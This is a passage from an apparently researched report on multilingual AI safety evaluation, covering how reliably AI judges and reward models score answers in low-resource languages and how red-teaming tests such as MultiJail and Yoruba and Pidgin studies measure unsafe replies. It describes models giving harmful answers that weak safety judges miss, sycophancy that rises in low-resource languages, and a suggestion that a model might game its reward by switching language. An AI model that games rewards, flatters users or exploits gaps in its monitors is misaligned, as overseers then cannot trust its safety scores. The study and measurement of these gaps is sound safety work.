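On mathematics, one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.002. Verdicts in European languages were closer to those in English. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, and Aya's multilingual training brought no clear benefit. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict raised its kappa on the reading test from 0.25 to 0.32. A majority vote among three open models usually beat the worst of the three, but on yes-or-no verdicts it beat the best of them in only two of the five tasks.

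Fu and Liu used only correct answers, because it is hard to produce wrong answers that are equivalent in many languages. The only mistake a judge could make was therefore to reject a good answer. The study measured something close to specificity, the share of good answers a judge accepts. It did not measure how often a judge passes a dangerous answer.

A judge can also be consistent without being right. One that passed every answer in every language would be perfectly consistent but useless. If a judge rates truly equivalent answers differently across languages, it must be wrong in at least one language, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Agreement with humans is a better test, though human standards also differ. In the joint test, an English and a French annotator read similar answers on how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, and only the French annotator thought the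 detail could be put to use.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether the same answers were harmful twice, once in the original language and once in English translation. Depending on the language, the two verdicts agreed 72.4% to 90.1% of the time, and a second translation system gave a similar range. A judge from another company, reading the originals, labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o in every language. In Igbo and Swahili, GPT-4o called more answers harmful after translation. It may have missed harm in the original, or the translation may have made harmless text look suspicious. The team had reference labels for English, Chinese and Hindi, but deciding between the two explanations would take readers of Igbo and Swahili.

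A judge's instructions can also affect its scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine ways of instructing four open judges in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer, one of the nine, raised the average score Gemma 3 gave the same answers by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. In Yoruba, one score fell by 2.16 points.

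The instructions that produced the highest scores also differed among the four judges. The judges' rankings of the nine methods had an average correlation of 0.46 for translations into high-resource languages and 0.04 for low-resource languages, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A developer who found the best instructions for an English judge would have little reason to expect them to work in Yoruba or with another judge. Mehrabi and colleagues used older models and mostly correct reference answers, so their study has the same main limitation as Fu and Liu's.

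### Where researchers check their judges

Variation this large is a reason to test judges in each language before use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) examines whether researchers do so. The team searched titles and abstracts in the main archive of research on language processing, as it stood in November 2025. Of 650 papers on AI judges, 49 also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages. The team read these 49 and found that 33 used a judge to evaluate text in such a setting.

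In 23 of the 33 studies, researchers had compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but some of these checks did not cover all the languages the judge was used in. One group built a judge to rate dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but checked it against human ratings only in English. Another translated an English test into Arabic and relied on the judge's track record in English.

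Eight papers reported no check of the AI judge, and three of these used the judge on answers in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's range of languages. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as the correct answers.

Dependence on one company's models adds to the problem. GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers and were the only judges in ten. If GPT-4o misses certain problems in Nepali text, the next study may well miss them too. The papers also left out many languages. The team found no indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific islands, and only Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba from sub-Saharan Africa.

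The count of 33 is probably too low, since the search covered a single archive and did not include the names of individual languages. The count also covers only academic papers. Companies may test their judges more thoroughly in private, but their system cards rarely include the results.

### Results for other judges, including recent ones

Several 2026 studies compare AI judges with human annotators, with some good results. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which examines how readily models produce misinformation, found that three judges usually agreed with annotators more than 85% of the time. Agreement was strong in English, Arabic, French and Turkish, but lower and less consistent in Igbo. The judges only had to decide whether a model had complied or refused, which is among the easiest tasks for a judge.

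*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, used GPT-4o for the harder task of judging whether an answer was safe. In a sample of 400, its team found that GPT-4o had passed 33 harmful answers, some of which promoted caste stereotypes or medical misinformation, and had wrongly flagged 15 safe ones. The overall error rate of 12% is the same as in the invented Swahili example, and again most errors were misses.

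Safety classifiers also agree with human labels less often in some languages than in others. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard matched human labels on all 50 Korean answers, 86% of those in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. Gemma Guard matched 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. But the annotators read every answer in Korean, after GPT-5 had translated it, so some of the apparent errors in Swahili may be translation errors. With 50 answers per language, a gap of ten points could be chance, but the drop from Korean to Swahili is too large to be explained that way.

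The judges in these studies are mostly models from 2024 or early 2025, but researchers have begun to check newer ones. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had people check 185 answers that Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash had judged. Both judges agreed with people more closely on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it was harmful. The prompts used only English, Chinese and Spanish, and most put Chinese or Spanish phrases inside an English sentence, so the result provides little evidence about low-resource languages.

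GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable models, has judged factual answers well. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three annotators agreed with 90–93% of its labels (kappa 0.82–0.88). The paper does not break this result down by language, and the result concerns knowledge rather than safety. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human preferences. Its human labels include the most widely used set for testing judges, which is in English.

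Comparisons of 2026 frontier judges with native speakers in each language are much harder to find. The newest models probably read Swahili better than GPT-4o did, but they may not catch harmful answers as reliably in Swahili as in English. The judge in the joint test failed on answers it could presumably read well.

### How a weak judge makes a language look safer

A weak judge can make two languages look equally safe, as in the earlier example of 1,000 Swahili conversations. It can also reverse their order. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts in English and 15% in another language. The English judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In the other language, specificity is the same but sensitivity is only 50%, about what Japan measured for the first model. For 1,000 answers in each language, the results are:

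| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 150 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 90 | 75 |
| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 27 | 25.5 |
| Total flagged | 117 (11.7%) | 100.5 (about 10%) |
| Harmful answers missed | 10 | 75 |

The model is 50% more likely to give a harmful answer in the other language than in English, and users of that language receive more than seven times as many unnoticed harmful answers. But a developer who compares the flagged rates will conclude that the other language is safer. If the developer then spends the next round of safety work on English, the gap will widen.

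A simple correction exists. Flagged answers consist of harmful ones that the judge caught and acceptable ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the other language, the corrected estimate is (0.1005 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0705 / 0.47 = 15%. For English, it is 0.087 / 0.87 = 10%. The other language now has the higher rate, which is the correct order. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes.

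The formula works only with sensitivity and specificity measured in the language concerned. If the developer uses the English sensitivity of 90%, the estimate for the other language is 8.1%, further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. To measure sensitivity in that language, people have to label which answers are harmful, including those the judge passed. Reviewing only the flagged answers would not reveal the 75 harmful ones the judge missed. A second AI judge could find some of them, but it may have learned from much the same data and miss the same ones.

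Even good human labels leave some uncertainty. If the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the corrected rate in the example runs from 19% down to about 12%. The number of labels a check needs depends on how narrow that range has to be.

Human labels for one model's answers may not give the right correction for another model either. The Japanese judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable answers and 37% of the second's. Applying the second figure to the first model would give an estimated failure rate of 28%, when annotators found 20%. The difference may be chance, since the second model gave only 30 unacceptable answers, or it may be real, because one model's warnings might obscure harmful content more often than another's. The correction also changes only the estimated failure rate, and does not identify the missed answers or stop them from reaching anyone.

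### What would settle the size of the gap now

We can be fairly confident that AI judges from 2024 and early 2025 were less reliable in several other languages than in English, and that in safety tests they tended to miss harmful content. The weaker languages were often low-resource ones but sometimes included Japanese. It is uncertain how much of this still applies to the judges that developers use in late 2026. The encouraging results come mainly from well-resourced languages and easy questions.

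A direct test would collect current models' answers in perhaps a dozen languages, including English, and have at least two native speakers label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. The sample would need many harmful answers, especially ones that begin with a warning, and would have to include answers the judge had passed. Some prompts should be translated and others written locally. The judge should run with the instructions its developer uses in practice, since different instructions can change the result. The test would publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each language and type of harm.

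Testing AI judges across many languages is feasible. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) organised a shared research task across 30 languages, with AI judging as one of its five parts, and collected human annotations for it. Developers could do such testing more easily because they already hold the answers and the verdicts. They could publish the two figures for each language without releasing any harmful prompts.

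If the judge's sensitivity on difficult answers in Swahili and Telugu were within a few points of English, the first premise of the case for alarm would not hold. If the judge still caught only about half of the harmful answers, with few false alarms, the real rate of harmful answers in those languages would be about twice the rate it reports.

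## What unreliable reward signals do to training in other languages

A mistake by a reward model during training changes how the main model answers from then on, whereas the same mistake by an AI judge in a safety test gives the developer a wrong figure that a later check can correct.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual way of training one turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people will prefer the first answer:

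P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one a person prefers, and a lead of two points raises that chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In one common method of training the main model, the developer scores a group of its answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

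Suppose the model writes four answers to the mother's question about paracetamol, and the reward model gives them these invented scores:

| Answer | English score | Push in English | Swahili score | Push in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: child's dose | 3 | +1 | 1.1 | +1 |
| B: child's dose | 3 | +1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| C: adult dose | −1 | −1 | 1.1 | +1 |
| D: adult dose | −1 | −1 | 0.9 | −1 |

Training makes both correct answers more likely in English, but in Swahili it reinforces one correct answer and one dangerous answer equally. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because a 0.2-point difference in Swahili, which may be noise, affects training as much as a four-point difference does in English.

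Some developers skip the separate reward model. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives: training the main model directly on the preference pairs, and using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Both still depend on a person or an AI picking the better answer in each language.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 85% of the time in English and 60% of the time in another language. In 1,000 English comparisons, 850 push the main model the right way and 150 the wrong way, a net 700. In the other language, the net is only 200. The net signal per comparison is:

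net signal = 2 × accuracy − 1

This gives a signal of 0.70 in English and 0.20 in the other language. If the errors are random, they gradually cancel out as comparisons are added. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a signal 3.5 times weaker needs 3.5², or about 12 times, as many for the same precision. That assumes each comparison is equally noisy in both languages. If one answer is always clearly better, verdicts that are 60% accurate also vary more than verdicts that are 85% accurate, and the multiple rises to about 23. The extra comparisons must use new answers, since a reward model normally gives the same pair the same scores.

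When the reward model's errors are systematic, collecting more data does not fix the problem and can strengthen it. Suppose the reward model in the other language mostly rewards fluency. In half the pairs, the better answer is also the more fluent one, and the reward model picks it 90% of the time. In the other half, the more fluent answer is wrong, and the reward model picks the better answer only 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, but the net signal on the second half is −0.40 (30% right minus 70% wrong). After 1,000 comparisons from that half, training has pushed the model towards fluent wrong answers by a net 400, and after 12,000, by 4,800. The extra data makes the mother more likely to get the adult dose in reassuring Swahili.

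Some reward models respond to the wrong features. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 100 examples each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed either the central cultural fact in the answer or something superficial, such as its wording, its language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact changed. The weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so a model trained on them could earn a higher reward without getting its facts right.

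### How accurate reward models are in other languages

Gureja and colleagues built the first broad test of reward models outside English. They took about 2,870 prompts from an English test, each paired with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed prompts that were badly translated or made sense only in English. A reward model passed an item if it scored the better answer higher.

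AI judges used as reward models lost an average of 3% in accuracy compared with English. Purpose-built reward models and models trained directly on preferences each lost more than 8%, and the worst model of each of these two types lost more than 13%. Among the ten best models of all types, the average drop was about six points in both chat and safety but only two in reasoning, where answers are easier to verify. By the arithmetic above, making up for a fall in accuracy from 85% to 77% would require about 1.7 times as many comparisons if the errors were random, so random error looks manageable for most of these 23 languages.

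Part of the drop may come from the translations, since a better translation system raised scores by 1–3%. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also disagreed with some of the labels. Agreement was 80–87% at first and 94–98% after revisions. Most disagreements arose because a speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors and, after talking to the annotators, settled the labels according to what the test was meant to measure. That is defensible for a safety test, but it is also an example of the control over definitions that Olofsson objects to.

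Other tests fill some of the gaps, including MM-Eval and IndoPref, both described in *mR3* (2025). In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested four Indian languages. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares AI judges in seven languages, and *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends an English test of answers about images. Zhang and colleagues call their test CARB.

| Test | Languages | Design | What it leaves out |
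|---|---|---|---|
| *M-RewardBench* | 23 | English pairs, machine-translated, then checked by people | Languages of sub-Saharan Africa; cultural preferences |
| MM-Eval | 18, plus a subset in 122 | Chat, reasoning, safety and language skills | Matching texts for comparing one language with another |
| IndoPref | Indonesian | 522 hand-picked prompts and 4,099 pairs with human labels | All other languages |
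| CARB | 10 | Best of four answers on local knowledge, values, safety and idiom | Languages with very little data |
| *RELIC* | Bodo, Santali, Manipuri, Odia | Three English preference sets, translated and corrected by hand | Large reward models; effects on training |
| *PRIMEAPE* | 7, including Urdu and Yoruba | Preferences between answers, judged on five criteria | A large shared set (the non-English languages have 62 comparisons in common) |
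| *Lost in Translation* | 25 | English pairs with images, translated | Locally written prompts |

The results from India are the most worrying. Ghosal and colleagues tested two open reward models, chosen because they did well in languages such as Hindi, on three sets of preferences. Accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 62.5% and averaged 52.7% across the 24 results, when guessing would give 50%. At that average, the net signal is about 0.05, and a developer would need about 170 times as many comparisons as in English at 85% accuracy. One prompt asked how to start a car without its key. The reward model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one.

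The team then placed worked examples from related, better-resourced languages in front of each answer before the reward model scored it. Examples chosen to contrast good and bad answers raised safety accuracy in Santali from 43.8% to 67.9%. This method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but accuracy in the four languages still ranged from 58% to 78%. The team did not train a main model with the improved scores.

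Accuracy well below 50% is a sign of systematic error, since random guessing would be right about half the time. *M-Prometheus* (2025) reports that in Arabic, GPT-4o was right on 96% of ordinary chat pairs and 67% of harder ones. Three smaller judges, including one trained specifically to judge in many languages, were right on only 42–46% of the harder pairs. The same judges may do just as badly on these pairs in English, so language isn't necessarily the cause.

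The amount of data in a language does not always predict how well AI judges perform in it. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges scored highest in Hindi and Urdu and lowest in Norwegian and Yoruba on the comparisons shared across the non-English languages. Phi-4-mini, a small judge, returned a usable verdict only 1.9% of the time in Yoruba and 45.9% in Norwegian. Newer models are doing better, however. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2 and Qwen3.6 beat the original results on M-RewardBench.

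Gureja and colleagues left open whether reward models with better test scores lead to better training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with 17 different reward models. Accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models handled cultural questions. Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. A developer who picked a reward model by its M-RewardBench score would therefore have learned little about how the trained model would handle local knowledge. CARB had an advantage because its questions resemble those in the three final tests, and GPT-4o graded the answers in two of those tests. The experiment did not measure whether either benchmark predicts safety after training.

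### Scores that rise when the language changes

A reward model can rank two answers correctly in every language and still give the same answer a higher score in one language than in another. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models and four AI judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom. For the judges, the gap was about half a point on a five-point scale. Two further models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

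One reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same cut-off score for both languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English and was filtered out, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

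How a reward bonus for one language affects training depends on the training method. If all the answers to a prompt are in one language and get the same bonus, subtracting the group's average score removes it. But if a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score for further training, a bonus for Hindi lets through more bad answers in Hindi than in English. The bonus could also matter when a model answers the same prompt in different languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to raise its reward by switching language, though they did not test this. The model could switch to English or away from it, since Zhang and colleagues found two reward models that favoured English when scoring translated answers to questions about local culture.

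The cause is only partly clear. Scores were higher in languages where the text was harder for the reward model to predict, but language still made a difference after adjusting for this. Clumsy translation is an unlikely explanation, because it should lower scores. Correcting the scores separately for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. This correction is worth making, but it would not help a reward model that ranks answers in the wrong order.

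### Whether English training carries over

If preference training in English carried over fully to other languages, poor reward signals in Swahili would matter much less, because developers could do without them. The best-known evidence of such transfer is from 2024, when Wu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues found that reward models trained on English preferences could often score answers in other languages without further training, as Ghosal and colleagues recount. Hong's team called English a lingua franca for reward modelling. The studies of toxic language that Yong and colleagues cite also suggest that preference training in English carries over.

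In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) count Hong's study and another from 2024 by Dang and colleagues as evidence that preference training in English can improve refusals in other languages. They note that this work relied heavily on literal translations and on languages with at least a moderate amount of data. In newer work, *How I Aligned Your Model* supports transfer from several training languages, while Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training in English alone was insufficient even for other European languages.

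Transfer between languages can also do harm. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Neplenbroek and colleagues that English training against bias and toxicity carried over only partly to other languages and often made text in them worse. The result depended on how much of the language the model had already seen. Hsu and colleagues argue that safety training cannot supply cultural knowledge that a model lacks. Their classifier for Taiwanese Mandarin, built on a model that already knew local usage, clearly beat a leading general-purpose classifier on local harms. But it had also received safety training on Taiwanese examples, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two advantages mattered.

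The language of the training prompts also matters. One experiment in *CroCo* used preference pairs whose better and worse answers were in different languages. Results were best when the prompt was in the language of the better answer. When it was in the language of the worse answer, performance fell in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French.

#### Internal signals in four African languages

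Oppong and colleagues looked for transfer inside the model, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as it finished reading each prompt. The average state for harmful English prompts minus the average for safe ones gives a direction that earlier research has linked to refusals. They calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

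retained share = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference) × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the other language moved the model as far in the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts did. A negative share would mean that they moved it in the opposite direction.

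The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%, but in a Mistral model the share for Swahili was −7%. Within each language, literal translations and versions that native speakers rewrote for local settings gave very similar directions, so the weak link to English was not confined to local expressions. The Mistral model answered one harmful request in coherent Swahili, which suggests that it understood the request but failed to refuse it.

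The team claims only correlation. The models had only 7–8 billion parameters and no specific safety training in African languages. They also split words in some of these languages, especially Amharic, into many small fragments, which may have distorted the measurements. A model could in principle refuse through some other internal route, so a low share would not necessarily mean that it was unsafe. The team did estimate that the models would begin with a standard refusal phrase only about 1% of the time, but this estimate misses refusals in other words or in an unexpected language.

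#### Agreement with the user in 38 languages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages and on 33 topics. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and checked which of the two the model considered more probable per token, the unit of text it processes. This avoids having to judge garbled answers in languages the model writes badly. The table gives the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply was more probable:

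| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | Almost absent from training (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, had almost no gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and vocabularies designed for those languages. If so, developers can fix a shortage of data for the languages they choose, though the gap returned in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

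Much of the rise may reflect a weaker ability to tell the two replies apart rather than a greater tendency to agree, which would be less alarming. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time, and many of the rates in the last column are close to 50%. But this cannot explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics in some of these languages. The study also tested only finished models of up to 24 billion parameters. It describes part of its evidence as causal, but it did not vary the training, so it cannot distinguish a failure of transfer from a poor grasp of the language.

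### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same starting model in several ways and change only the preference data or the reward. For Swahili, they would need at least four versions:

- one with no preference training;
- one trained on English preferences alone;
- one trained on English and then on Swahili answers scored by an English-trained reward model;
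- one trained on English and then on Swahili answers scored by a reward model that had learned from native speakers' choices.

Native speakers would grade the answers for harm, usefulness and quality of language, without knowing which version wrote them. If English-only training did nearly as well as training with native speakers' choices, that would be strong evidence for transfer. If adding the English-trained reward model made Swahili answers worse than English-only training did, the reward model's errors would be doing damage. If even native speakers' choices brought little improvement, the problem would more likely be the model's basic knowledge of Swahili, as Hsu's argument implies.

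Two further versions could compare the effects of random and systematic errors. Both would use a reward model that was right 60% of the time, but in one its mistakes would be random and in the other they would favour fluent answers. With more comparisons, the first version should improve and the second should give more answers that are fluent but wrong.

The experiment should include Spanish as a well-resourced comparison and at least one language with less data than Swahili. Oppong and colleagues also recommend activation patching, in which researchers copy part of the model's internal state from one run into another. If copying the state from a harmful English prompt into the Swahili run made the model refuse, that would be causal evidence that the missing English signal matters. University groups could run a first version on small models, since Zhang and colleagues have already trained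 a small model with 17 reward models, but only the developers could repeat the experiment on the largest closed models.

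## Whether users of other languages are less well protected

Training makes some answers more likely than others, but a user's protection depends on the answer the model actually gives. Researchers have put thousands of harmful requests to models in different languages and counted the unsafe replies. A smaller and patchier body of work describes mistakes in actual use, mostly in medicine. The tests give more precise figures, but an unsafe reply in a test does not show that anyone was harmed.

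### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

When a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, its Swahili safeguards may be weaker. But the Swahili prompts may also contain translation errors, or a few of them may be far harder than the rest. A raw failure rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Zhang and colleagues, who supplied the main evidence that English is sometimes the less safe language, tried to separate them with item response theory. Examiners use this method to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. They can also use it to find unfair questions, which pupils in one country get wrong more often than equally able pupils in another.

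In this case the pupils were 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. The questions were the 315 requests in MultiJail, each in ten languages. A model can refuse a request once and comply with it a minute later, so the team collected ten answers to every prompt from every configuration, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 graded them. The team's formula for the chance of a safe answer is:

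P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Inside the square brackets, the formula subtracts the difficulty of the request from the strength of the model:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness |
| δ | How far this model is stronger or weaker in this language |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English |
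| γ | The language's difficulty, the same for all models and prompts |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. Suppose a model has a robustness of 2 and a prompt a difficulty of 0.5, with α at 1 and δ at 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is 82%. If Swahili adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every prompt, the chance falls to 77%. If Swahili adds a further 1.5 for this prompt in particular, the chance falls to 43%. A developer who saw only the low rate might add Swahili safety training of every kind, even though most of the problem lay in one type of request.

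The answers alone do not determine how to divide the difficulty between γ, a language's general difficulty, and τ, the gap for each prompt in that language. Adding a point to Swahili's general difficulty and subtracting a point from every prompt's gap in Swahili would leave the predictions unchanged. The team therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved almost alike in every language as fixed points, and assumed that the other gaps were close to zero unless the answers gave strong evidence otherwise. The resulting formula predicted safety well in languages left out of the fitting. For model families left out of the fitting, a simple table of past failure rates predicted safety slightly better than the formula did.

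The models differed widely in safety. The safest Claude configuration gave unsafe answers 2.3% of the time, while the least safe Grok configuration did so 28.1% of the time. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier research, but 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English. On average, Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

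The 22 configurations that did worst in English represent only about half a dozen models, because many are the same model at a different setting for randomness. They are all 16 Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. The team then repeated the test with XSafety, another multilingual set of prompts. Again 22 configurations did worst in English, out of 53, but Grok's share fell to eight and GPT, which had none in the first test, had eight. Some models can therefore be less safe in English than in other languages, but which ones seems to depend on the test.

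Nobody has explained the reversal. MultiJail's requests were originally written in English, so they may work better in that language, although Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely. Failure to understand the other languages does not fully explain Grok's results. A small GPT model checked Grok's answers and attributed only 2.2% to incomprehension, and English remained six to nine points less safe than the low-resource languages.

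Low-resource languages did worse in two ways that an average can hide. First, answers varied more between attempts, so a single round of testing can miss an unsafe answer that a user later receives. Second, more prompts were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty (44% of prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages). The largest gaps were more often in requests about theft, property crime and weapons than in those about abstract subjects such as discrimination.

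Mistranslation explains some of the most extreme gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found problems in 106 of them (11%), 40 of which were poor or unintelligible. A request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car, so the test could count a harmless answer as a failure to refuse. Across all prompts, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. The native speakers also looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and in 12 they found a concept foreign to the culture or a phrasing that no longer sounded threatening.

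The English originals have faults too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. One prompt asked how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a model that refused to help would have scored as safe.

### Answers that are safe because the model did not understand

Failure to understand barely affected Grok's results, but it dominated those of several models in Yoruba, which about 42 million people speak. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English and is Nigeria's most widely used everyday language. They adapted 172 prompts from English test sets to Nigerian conditions, wrote 228 new ones and translated all 400. The prompts covered hateful language, harmful instructions,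 political manipulation and cultural stereotypes.

Two native speakers per language labelled a sample of 2,160 answers, or 120 for each model in each language. They marked whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

| Model | Refused, English | Harmful, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
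| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 13% | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | 18% | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 16% | 0% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 60% | 0% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 34% | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 13% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Four of the six models gave a smaller share of harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, but for three of them this is weak evidence of safety because they hardly understood the language. Llama 3.1 sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and Aya sometimes produced stock phrases on an unrelated subject. Only Gemini understood most of the prompts and still gave few harmful answers.

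The raw share of harmful answers can make a model look safer in a language it understands poorly. Aya's share fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba, but the share of prompts it understood fell almost in proportion, from 68% to 28%. If its harmful answers came mainly from prompts it understood, then it was about as likely to give a harmful answer to those prompts in Yoruba as in English.

A model's safety score in Yoruba may therefore get worse as its Yoruba improves. A Telugu annotator's labels in the joint government test suggested a similar pattern. The larger of the two Llama models was safer than the smaller one in English, but in Yoruba it understood more and gave nearly three times as many harmful answers. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but developers who improve how well a model understands a language should expect to do new safety work at the same time.

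Pidgin allows a cleaner comparison, because most of the models understood it much better. Qwen3 understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts, and 28% of its answers were harmful, compared with 13% in English. Llama 3.3's share rose from 16% to 31%, while Gemini's hardly changed. The increases for Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 are larger than the few points that could be due to chance with 120 answers per model and language. Requests for cultural stereotypes succeeded most often in Pidgin, at 44% across all models.

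The annotators labeled GPT-4o Mini as understanding only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, so the annotators may have mistaken some refusals for a lack of understanding. Such mislabeling is less of a concern in Yoruba, where five of the six models refused almost no prompts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may understand far more Yoruba.

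Anyanwu and colleagues recommend that researchers publish comprehension rates next to safety scores. This would also help reveal a failure that safety tests usually ignore. If a mother in Dar es Salaam asks about paracetamol and the chatbot just repeats her question, it hasn't recommended a dangerous dose, but she still doesn't know how much to give.

UbuntuGuard, the African benchmark that Olofsson cites, tests whether a model can apply a written safety policy, as a safety classifier does in a live product. It covers ten low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Igbo. The 155 experts who wrote its queries appear to be those of the Amplify Initiative, which Anyanwu and colleagues credit with 8,091 queries in seven languages.

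Anyanwu and colleagues report that one model's F1 score on UbuntuGuard fell from 36.94 in English to 1.41 in African languages. F1 runs from 0 to 100 here, and both missed violations and false alarms lower it. This is an extreme case, since even the English score is poor. In general, models with broad training did better than models built specifically for safety. A company that adds a specialised English-centred classifier to its chatbot may therefore add little protection in Yoruba.

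### The pattern across fifty studies

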